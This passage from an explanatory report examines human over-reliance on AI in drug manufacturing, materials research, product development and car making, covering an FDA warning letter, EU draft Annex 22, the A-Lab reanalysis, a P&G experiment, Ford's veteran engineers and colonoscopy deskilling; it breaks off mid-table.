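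FDA had taken this position publicly before it sent the letter. In January 2026 Tina Kiang, who heads the division of regulations and guidance in FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, told a conference that AI "is still software" and that people make the decisions. She also said the quality unit is responsible for how a company uses AI output (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*).

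By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs, but some of its products were still on the market and had not expired. FDA gave the firm 15 working days to reply and set out what it expected:

- Purolea must list the discontinued drugs, explain how it will verify the products already sold, and commit to rapid action, such as a recall, if complaints or tests reveal poor quality.
- It must notify FDA before making drugs again, and should then hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.
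- If it uses AI for this work again, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent.

Taken literally, the last demand covers an answer in a chat window as well as a finished procedure. It might not have prevented the missing validation, because a reviewer can only clear what the agent has written. A reviewer who knew as little as the owner would have signed the documents, and the process would still have lacked validation. The consultant is the better remedy because they would know what was missing. FDA's regulations also require staff to have suitable education, training and experience for their jobs, so an unqualified reviewer's signature would not comply.

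### How much of this was the AI's fault?

Purolea had serious failings besides its use of AI. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. Its quality unit failed to ensure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. FDA also classed the firm's shingles and herpes products as unapproved drugs.

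Purolea also relied on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report the suppliers' own test results, without checking that the tests were reliable. This is the same kind of over-reliance, on supplier documents rather than AI, and it supports the view that the case was a familiar kind of failure in quality oversight. Richardson inferred from problems "so rudimentary" that nobody at the firm knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognise bad advice. Hubmayr agrees that FDA applied its existing standard rather than creating a new one for AI.

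Hubmayr nevertheless thinks AI contributed, and there is a reasonable argument for this. Without AI, an owner who knew little about the rules would have had to get the documents elsewhere, and a competent consultant would probably have raised validation in the first meeting. With an AI agent, the owner could obtain a full set of documents without talking to anyone who knew the subject. However, templates copied from another company could have had the same effect, and a firm that skipped basic ingredient tests might have skipped validation whatever advice it received.

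The two views are compatible, and one company's case isn't enough to tell how much AI contributed. The letter is good evidence of how FDA will treat unreviewed AI documents, but not of how often AI causes firms to make mistakes, or of what happens at companies whose reviewers are competent and do their job.

### When every single approval looks right

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European case in which a drug company used AI to classify deviations, which are departures from procedure or other unexpected events. The tool read a description of the event, asked a few questions and proposed a risk level. The quality team then approved each classification.

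A periodic review found that no deviation at one site had ever been rated high-risk, although some should have been. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile", and when they were absent it rated the event low or medium. Bhandari gives no figures and doesn't name the company, so nobody can check the account, but the mechanism is plausible.

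This company would have met FDA's demand of Purolea, because a person from the quality team had cleared every output. The error was visible only across many classifications. Suppose one deviation in ten is normally high-risk. Ten in a row without a high rating would happen by chance about 35% of the time, and 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. A reviewer who approves classifications one at a time without keeping count has no reason to become suspicious at the fiftieth. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

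### Europe's draft rules for AI in medicines manufacturing

The European Union (EU) is writing rules that would deal with such cases more directly. They will form Annex 22 to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines regulators that extends beyond Europe. The six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, went out for consultation in July 2025.

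It covers AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, companies could use only models that are static, so they do not keep learning during use, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A camera model with fixed settings could qualify, but the rule would exclude a soft sensor that retrains itself every night. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical work, companies could use them if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

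One reason for the second condition is that a test result is less informative about a tool that may answer the same question differently tomorrow, as Kim's language models sometimes did. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds that several of the draft's other controls are hard to apply to a language model:

- The company can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data if it can't inspect that data.
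- The model's explanation of an answer is more generated text and may not reflect how it reached the answer.
- A high probability for the next word doesn't mean that the statement is true.
- The supplier may change the model without the drug company noticing.

These are good reasons for caution, but repeatable output can still be wrong. A deterministic program that left validation out of its documents would do so every time. Drapeau also points out that drug companies already work with variable components, including biological tests and people, and control them through limits, monitoring and training. ISPE (2025) made a similar objection in the consultation. It wants companies to be allowed to use generative AI in critical applications if they evaluate it rigorously and justify its use based on the risk.

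ISPE's complaint that the draft doesn't explain "direct impact" is harder to dismiss. A specification determines which batches pass, so an AI that writes one seems to affect product quality directly. But a company could argue that the impact is indirect because the quality unit approves the document first. If regulators accepted that argument, the exclusion would have little effect, because almost any use of AI would count as non-critical once somebody signed the output.

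### Less testing of the model in exchange for monitoring the operator

Two clauses apply only where a model gives input to a person's decision and the company has reduced its effort to test the model. Clause 3.3 requires the company to describe the operator's responsibility and to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires records of the human review. Staff may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

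Bhandari calls this a trade, and Drapeau generalizes that a company that knows less about the model has to know more about the person. That is sensible, since a signature alone would not be enough, but the formula from the vial example shows how demanding the trade is. To keep escaped defects at 1% with a model that misses 5%, inspectors may overlook up to 20% of the defects that the model missed. If the model's true miss rate is 15%, they may overlook only about 7%, and a company that had tested the model less would not know which limit applied.

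"Consistent performance" is also a weak standard for detecting over-reliance, because an inspector who always accepts the model's verdict is perfectly consistent. The more important measure is how often the inspector catches the model's mistakes. The draft doesn't mention how companies can measure and improve this, which belongs with the organisational measures discussed later.

If a company tests its model fully, neither clause requires it to monitor the person who uses the output. That could be a mistake. Workers at Siemens who saw only the accurate model's score did worse than the model alone, and more testing of the model would not have revealed this.

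ISPE objects to clause 10.5 for a different reason. It considers a review of every output too prescriptive and suggests automated monitoring that alerts experts when something looks abnormal. This would spare reviewers a lot of tedious work, but they would then depend on a second automated system to flag what needs checking. In Bhandari's case, that system would have needed to compare sites, because "low" and "medium" are ordinary ratings and would not have set off an alarm for unusual individual results.

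Other parts of the draft would have helped in that case. Companies would have to define subgroups of inputs, for example by site, and include all of them in the test data. They would have to watch for inputs unlike those the model was meant for, and assess any change in how they use the model. During testing, experts would review which features drove the model's decisions, with heatmaps where suitable. For a camera system, that review could uncover misplaced marks like those that misled people in the chocolate experiment.

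Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To comply, a company needs to know how well its people do the job now, and according to Drapeau most companies have never measured this. The comparison is also incomplete where a person stays involved, because it covers the model's performance alone and not how well the person and the model perform together.

### Still a draft

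The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. Industry associations at the meeting asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI in critical applications.

EMA then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group discussed it in private on the second. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions about how well guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do or output) prevent invented data and wrong recommendations, and how much human oversight companies still need when they have them. Another question was whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that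 EMA may relax the exclusion, but EMA has not announced a decision.

The timetable has also slipped. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. There was still no final text when Bhandari's article appeared on November 4, 2026, so the wording on operators and generative AI may still change.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, goes further than the draft annex in one respect, because it names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Under Article 14, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary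 skills.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. When the Act was adopted in 2024, that list included the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, but not the laws on medicines. The second group is AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum decisions and the evaluation of employees. Most of the tools discussed so far therefore seem to fall outside Article 14, even if product quality depends heavily on them.

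| System in a plant | Draft Annex 22 | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera model that accepts or rejects vials | Allowed after testing | Probably doesn't apply |
| Language model that drafts drug specifications | Not allowed if the use is critical | Probably doesn't apply |
| AI that shuts down a pressure vessel in an emergency | Applies only if the shutdown directly affects a medicine | May apply, as a safety component |
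| AI that evaluates inspectors' performance | Not specifically addressed | Probably applies |

Oddly, the last row means that if a drug company used AI for the operator monitoring that the draft annex requires, Article 14 could cover the monitoring system but not the inspection system that the operators use.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke says they create no new obligations but use concrete examples to indicate how regulators are likely to apply the rules. The consultation ran until July 23, 2026.

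Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the duty of awareness will achieve much. The duty falls on the supplier, but automation bias also depends on how the user's organisation arranges the work. A camera supplier can put a warning in the manual but can't stop a factory from giving one inspector three lines to watch. The Berlin experiments, in which a warning was not enough, give another reason for doubt.

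Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving over-reliance requires knowing what the right decision would have been. That is a serious obstacle in an asylum case but often a smaller one in a plant, where ground truth is easier to obtain.

An amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which are now due to take effect by December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and by August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, according to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026).

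## AI in formulation and materials research

Chemists who follow a bad suggestion from AI usually find out when they make the recipe. Experiments therefore provide much of the checking that a quality unit does in manufacturing, which should make R&D one of the safer places to take its advice. However, an experiment reveals only the properties that somebody measures, and in some automated laboratories software also interprets the measurements.

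### How a recipe model picks the next trial

A recipe model learns from a table of past trials, with one row for each recipe and its measured result, such as the hardness of a coating. One common model, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes have similar properties. For any new recipe, it gives a prediction and a standard error, the typical size of the prediction's error. The standard error is small near past trials and grows with distance from them.

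A selection rule combines the two numbers to pick the next trial. Chemists make that recipe, add the result to the table and update the model. This loop is called Bayesian optimisation.

Suppose a coating needs a hardness of at least 80, and the best trial so far reached 81. The model compares two new recipes (all the numbers are invented):

| | Recipe A, close to past trials | Recipe B, far from past trials |
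|---|---|---|
| Predicted hardness | 82 | 88 |
| Standard error | 2 | 15 |
| Chance of at least 80 | 84% | 70% |
| Chance of at least 95 | Almost zero | 32% |
| Expected improvement on 81 | 1.4 | 10.1 |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of meeting the specification is:

chance of passing = Φ((predicted hardness − 80) ÷ standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Recipe A's predicted hardness is one standard error above the limit, so its chance of meeting the limit is Φ(1), or 84%. Recipe B's is about half a standard error above, so its chance is Φ(0.53), or 70%. A chemist who looks only at predicted hardness would choose B, which is almost twice as likely to fail as A.

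Yet B may be the right recipe to try next. Many selection rules use the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. B scores far higher on this measure because it might turn out much harder than anything in the table. If it doesn't, the company has used up one trial but learned something about an unexplored region. B is therefore a good experiment but not necessarily a good product, and someone who sends it straight to a customer is using the software's suggestion for the wrong purpose.

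B's standard error is also less reliable than A's, because B is far from past trials and the estimate there depends mostly on the model's assumptions about how quickly hardness changes from one recipe to another. If B's true standard error were 30, its chance of passing would fall to about 60%.

### What the table of trials leaves out

Past trials often come from one or two deliveries of raw material. If variation between lots of filler typically shifts the coating's hardness by 3 points, recipe A's real standard error is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6. Its chance of passing drops from 84% to 71%, about the same as B's. The chemist could not see this in the model's output, because the table has no column for the lot.

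Shelf life and scale-up cause similar problems. A coating that is hard after a day may soften over a year, and a two-tonne tank heats and mixes more slowly than a beaker. Models that learn from publications have further gaps. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), reports of inorganic synthesis often omit critical factors, some of which may be unknown.

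*Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) describes a food company's trials in which an agent based on a language model first chose seven ingredients for a yogurt and nine for a cottage cheese from a catalogue of about 88,000. The recipes could include no others. Bayesian optimisation then proposed three recipes in each of ten rounds, varying the amounts of the chosen ingredients. If the agent had overlooked a useful ingredient, none of the 30 recipes could have revealed it. Each round took only about four hours in the laboratory, so the results could not show how well the products would keep over several weeks.

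Even the properties that chemists do measure can mislead them if they pick the best of many results. If 24 recipes all have a true hardness of 79 and the measurement error is typically 2 points, the highest of the 24 readings would be about 83 on average, so a recipe that fails the specification would seem to pass comfortably. The remedy is to make the chosen recipe again and measure the new sample. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes a search for colour recipes that includes this check, in which a robot can try 24 of the 146 possible mixtures. The measured colour depends on the lighting, the camera position and how long the liquid has settled, so the method tests the chosen recipe on independent preparations.

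There seem to be few published cases from coatings, polymers, food or medicines in which a model's recipe failed in testing. This scarcity is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, since companies have few reasons to publish them and failed trials are a normal part of optimisation. In *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (2025), simulated searches for new alloys started from 40 known ones and often failed in the early rounds, but those failures improved later choices. A serious failure would be one that the team mistook for a success, and the best-documented dispute over whether this happened comes from academic materials research.

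### A robotic laboratory reports 41 new compounds

In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, working with Google DeepMind, published the first results from a robotic laboratory called A-Lab. A-Lab makes inorganic powders, a class of materials that includes pigments and battery ingredients. The chemical company Umicore paid for part of the work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days.

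The process had four steps:

1. The researchers selected targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. Calculations predicted that each one would be stable or very nearly so.
2. A model trained on published procedures proposed up to five recipes per target, and a second model chose the temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays.
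4. Software identified what the sample contained. If the target made up half of it or less, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

The last step replaced a chemist's judgement. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound has its own pattern of peaks. The pattern can be hard to read because the peaks of a mixture overlap, and similar structures can have almost identical patterns.

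For each target, the researchers trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared its elements. They ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off at random, then took the most common answer and used the share of versions that gave it as the confidence level. The answers are less independent than they seem because all the versions learned from the same list of candidates, and none can identify a compound missing from that list.

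A second program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method adjusts a model of the sample, including the spacing of the atoms and the proportions of each compound, until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A close match shows that the target could explain the pattern, but something else might explain it equally well.

### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab results on social media soon after publication. He then examined them with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024), concluded that A-Lab had made only three of the 58 targets as predicted, and that none of the three was new.

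Their main objection concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal, two metals such as magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, as if one stood only on the black squares of a chessboard and the other only on the white. In a disordered crystal, they are scattered over all the squares. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because disorder is difficult to calculate. Many of A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

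An ordered arrangement of atoms often produces extra peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern. The predicted form of one target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have had a peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern had none. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a mixed oxide of magnesium and nickel that chemists have studied for many years. For another target, the distinguishing peak would have been at 9.3°, but A-Lab's measurements started at 10° and would have missed it. Five more samples were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

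The reanalysis covers 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley researchers obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. For 36 of them, the original analysis had estimated that the target compound made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of those 36. The table's last column lists the check that would have exposed each problem.

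| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Look at the measured and calculated patterns together |
| The structure in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 | Compare the two structures |
| Nothing showed that the metals were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 | Fit the disordered version too, and look for the extra peaks |
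| The compound was already known | 3 | Search the literature |

The first and third checks together would have exposed a problem in 34 of the 36. Both require some knowledge of chemistry. A numerical measure of fit can't replace them, because a missing peak can refute the whole identification but may change the number no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does.

The third check would not always have given an answer. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms of one of the yellow pigments look nearly the same. But a chemist who compared them would have seen that the measurement could not support a claim of a new compound. Leeman and colleagues also recommend measuring the composition of each sample, which can help reveal a mixture.

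People checked some of the poor fits before publication. Where the Berkeley researchers suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version and counted the target as made. They tested whether some form of the target could explain the pattern, but they also needed to test whether a known compound could. People in the chocolate experiment made a similar mistake when they checked only the bar inside the red box.

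The reanalysis by Leeman and colleagues also has a weakness, because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. They do not present their own fits as definitive.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the Berkeley team, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also presented new data to support the results, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. Such evidence doesn't settle the dispute about order, because an ordered crystal and its disordered version contain the same elements in the same proportions.

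In 2026 the team published an Author Correction in *Nature*, explaining that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 compounds as in the reanalysis. Reviewers assessed the new analysis before publication.

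The corrected paper, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%. The original stated that, to the researchers' knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets, and states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

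This definition explains much of the gap between 36 successes and three. If a sample is a known, disordered pigment, Szymanski and colleagues can count it as the target, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a failed attempt to make something new, even though they may agree about what the sample contains. In other cases they disagree about the contents. Leeman and colleagues attribute some patterns to mixtures of known compounds, whereas Szymanski and colleagues maintain in their corrected paper that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target.

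The critics were right about novelty, as the researchers largely concede in their correction. The original data and outside review strengthen the correction's case on identification, but the researchers were judging their own work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic research, accepts the corrected figures as evidence that A-Lab could run a series of experiments automatically.

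Even by the team's own count, the data could not support four of the 40 successes the software reported. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing the next experiment, which was the software's main purpose, but it is too high for announcing a discovery. A company that relied on such results for a patent would also risk claiming something its data could not support.

Checking every pattern by hand would be slow, since A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. Leeman and colleagues point out that if human analysis becomes the slowest step, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. A company could reduce the work by letting the software guide routine trials and asking a chemist to examine only the results it plans to build on.

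### Testing predicted compounds by hand

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested how often predicted compounds form when chemists do both the synthesis and the analysis. They took 34 metallic and related compounds that the Materials Project or two similar databases listed as stable or nearly so, melted the elements together in an electric arc, and compared each X-ray pattern with ordered and disordered structures.

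| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure formed | 6 |
| The right composition formed a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version or another solid solution formed | 11 |
| The sample separated into other compounds | 11 |
| The predicted structure was absent and the products were unclear | 4 |

Of the six compounds in the first row, only three were clearly new. Two were already known, and one had a structure that chemists knew from a slightly different composition. By the researchers' strict standard, 3 of 34 predictions (9%) succeeded.

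The 9% success rate can't be generalized to other methods or materials. Arc melting is only one way to make a compound, and some of the compounds that failed to form might do so by a slower route. The rate also depends heavily on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, all from a single well-understood family, and another in which none of 15 did. A manager therefore can't infer from a database's overall reputation how accurate its predictions will be for the company's own materials.

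Some warnings were available before synthesis. A separate model estimates from composition alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed a disordered version of the predicted structure, and no more than 20% for the six that formed as predicted. However, several other targets with a low probability of disorder separated into other compounds. The databases also had conflicting entries. One listed Ti₂Pt₈Ge as slightly stable and another listed it as highly unstable, and the predicted structure did not form.

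Di Gianluca and colleagues also had trouble establishing what was new. They had screened out known compounds mainly with the databases, but a later literature search found earlier reports of three of the compounds they had made. The Materials Project labelled one of these "theoretical", although the main database of measured crystals contained it. A-Lab's researchers had used the same label as their first filter for targets, then checked further against published sources.

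### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Research starts with ideas, which can take months to develop before anyone tests them. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied this early stage through an experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G), whose products include toothpaste and nappies. The 2025 working paper had 776 participants, and the final version analyses 791.

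Between May and July 2024, R&D and commercial staff each spent a day working on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side. Everyone produced five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones involved AI.

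| | Quality compared with people working alone without AI |
|---|---|
| Pairs without AI | +0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) |
| Individuals with AI | +0.37 (about 10%) |
| Pairs with AI | +0.39 (about 10%) |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI did not score significantly higher on average than pairs without it, but about 15% of the AI-assisted pairs' proposals ranked in the top 10%, compared with 6% of those from people working alone without AI. AI also made R&D staff's proposals less technical and commercial staff's more technical, which suggests that it supplied some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought.

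People with AI were worse at choosing the best of their own five ideas. They picked it about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for random choice. The gap between the best and worst ideas was similar in all groups, so the difference was not simply due to AI users having ideas closer in quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's approval may have weakened people's judgement, or that people understood the ideas less well because they hadn't worked them out themselves. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and choosing ideas was not one of its two main preregistered questions.

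This could be a sign of over-reliance, but the ideas that AI users chose were still better on average than those that others chose, because all five of their ideas tended to be better. Their results would have improved further if they had chosen as well as the pairs without AI.

Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's text in their proposals, while some kept none of it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that a person can question the AI at length and then keep its wording. The share of text kept is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance, as is the technicians' rate of agreement with their diagnostic aid. The AI users did not seem overconfident. They were about 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect to place in the top tenth.

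The experiment measured how experts rated the quality of written proposals. Nobody made a prototype for the experiment, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues could not observe what the company later developed or sold. The experts' ratings of feasibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but such ratings can't show whether a toothpaste stays stable in its tube. The researchers also did not plant any wrong advice, so the experiment has the same gap as the formaldehyde study.

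P&G employs four of the eleven authors and gave money to the Harvard institute that took part. The blind ratings and the preregistered design make it less likely that these ties affected the main result.

Proposals written with AI were also more alike than those written without it. For a company that funds several projects at once, this could matter more than the quality of any single idea. If ten projects rely on the same thickener and it breaks down in storage, all ten fail.

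## Loss of expertise when AI takes over quality work

The staff at P&G used their chatbot for one day and had already learned their jobs without it. When a company lets AI do quality work for years, the people who could spot the AI's mistakes may leave, and those who stay may get out of practice.

The carmaker Ford's loss of experienced people is well documented. Car making isn't a process industry, because workers assemble separate parts that an inspector can see, remove and replace. But no drug or chemical company seems to have spoken as openly as Ford about relying too much on automated quality work.

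### What Ford's executives said

SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* quotes two Ford executives who told reporters on June 24, 2026, how the company had improved the quality of its cars. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought AI would produce a high-quality product if simply given the design requirements.

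Design requirements state what a part must do, but they may not record why a part that met them all still failed on an earlier model. In an invented example, a requirement might specify the force a hose clip must withstand, while an engineer who has worked on three generations of the truck may remember that assembly workers couldn't reach the clip well enough to close it fully. According to *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026), Poon said that many of Ford's most experienced engineers had retired or left before the company had put such knowledge into its AI systems.

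Over three years Ford brought in about 350 veterans, whom it calls "gray beards". They train younger engineers, correct the AI tools and run mandatory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They have no daily production duties.

The executives' published remarks don't include the AI tools' error rate or any specific defect the tools missed, so it is impossible to calculate how much Ford over-relied on the tools. The executives spoke the day before the market research firm JD Power published a quality ranking with Ford at the top of the mainstream brands, so they had little to lose by admitting past mistakes.

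It isn't clear which AI tools fell short at Ford. According to CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short*, the company's AI cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. But Poon was talking about design requirements, and Ford has kept its cameras. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants. The system uses ordinary smartphones to check things like hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator, who can correct a fault before the part moves down the line.

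A camera can show that a hose is disconnected, but not that it will crack after two years because somebody chose the wrong rubber. Ford could therefore sensibly rely less on AI in design while using more of it on the assembly line. Ford has also added more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests, according to trade journalist Matt Brogang.

### Rehired, hired or promoted?

According to SupplyChainBrain, many of the 350 engineers were former Ford employees and others came from suppliers, so the many headlines saying that Ford had "rehired" them were only partly true. In its own announcement, Ford (2026) says it "hired" roughly 300. That number seems to cover only the vehicle engineering division, which may explain the difference.

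Ford later told the website Motor1 that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had never left. Rosenholtz added the statement to *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* on July 2. None of these accounts states how many people returned, joined from elsewhere or already worked at Ford.

The claim that AI had replaced the engineers has less support. It appears in the Tom's Guide headline *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, and Rosenholtz suggests that Ford may have rehired people it had let go in favour of AI. But in the remarks reporters quoted, no executive said that Ford had dismissed anyone because of AI.

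In August 2022 Ford cut 3,000 jobs, including those of some of its many combustion-engine engineers, shortly after chief executive Jim Farley said the company had "skills that don't work anymore" (Fortune, 2022). *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (Michigan Public, 2023) reports that in June 2023 the company began notifying several hundred more engineers and other salaried staff that they would lose their jobs. Ford said it made both rounds of cuts to reduce costs as it moved to electric vehicles. Confidence in automated tools may have made managers more willing to let experienced people go, but the published accounts contain no evidence of this. The three years of recruiting began at about the time of the second round, so Ford may have been dismissing some experienced engineers while it looked for others.

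The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, exaggerates the story further by attributing 94 recalls and several fatal crashes to the AI's lack of expert knowledge. The crashes involved BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system for customers, and have nothing to do with whether Ford's engineers relied too much on AI in the factory. The executives also did not attribute the recalls to AI alone.

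### Why the ranking and the recalls can't settle it

Ford's quality figures point in different directions:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among mainstream brands (JD Power) | 10th | 1st |
| Problems per 100 new Fords | 193 | 152 |
| Problems per 100 new vehicles, all brands | 192 | 175 |
| Ford recalls in the US | 153 | 85 by November 9 |
| Vehicles in those recalls | 13.0 million | More than 14.2 million by November 9 |

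The first three rows come from a yearly survey of people who have bought or leased a new car, which JD Power (2026) combines with repair records. The 2026 survey had 78,514 respondents, covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and counts annoyances as well as defects. Better cupholders contributed more than any other item to the industry's improvement that year. JD Power also gives awards to factories based only on defects and malfunctions, and its gold award for the Americas went to a Hyundai plant in Mexico.

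Ford had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. The industry as a whole had 17 fewer, so the other 24 need an explanation specific to Ford. The company improved most in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections) and attributes this to better software, so the veterans' reviews of mechanical parts are unlikely to be the main reason for Ford's improvement.

Ford also made many other changes in those years. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one manager. It replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in these areas, sent teams into suppliers' factories, overhauled its software testing and installed more AI cameras. To separate the veterans' effect from that of the other changes, Ford would have had to start the veterans' reviews on some models earlier than on others and compare the two groups, but nothing suggests that it did.

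The recalls can't show that the veterans failed, either. Galhotra calls them a "lagging indicator" because a recall this year can involve a car designed long before the first veteran arrived. He expects the numbers to fall but couldn't say when. The number of recalled vehicles also depends on a few very large recalls. By late September, Ford had issued 75 recalls covering 14.04 million vehicles (Kalmowitz, 2026, *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*). The next ten recalls added only about 0.2 million.

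Still, some of the recalled vehicles are new. Daily Voice's *Ford Recalls 78K+ Pickup Trucks, Lincoln SUVs* (2026) describes three October recalls that affect only the 2025 to 2027 model years. In one, an anti-rust oil can damage the coating on a circuit board, and the car may then shift into neutral while someone is driving it. A design review is meant to catch this kind of interaction between two materials. But the three recalls make up only about half a percent of the vehicles Ford has recalled this year, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar problems the reviews have prevented.

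### Doctors who went back to working without AI

Ford's difficulty was mainly that knowledge left with the people who had it. Whether people who stay also lose skill is easier to measure, and the best-known measurement comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can watch the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of how well doctors search is:

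adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

Four centres in Poland introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. They then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, so the same 19 doctors, all experienced, still did some unaided. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the centres introduced AI.

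| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
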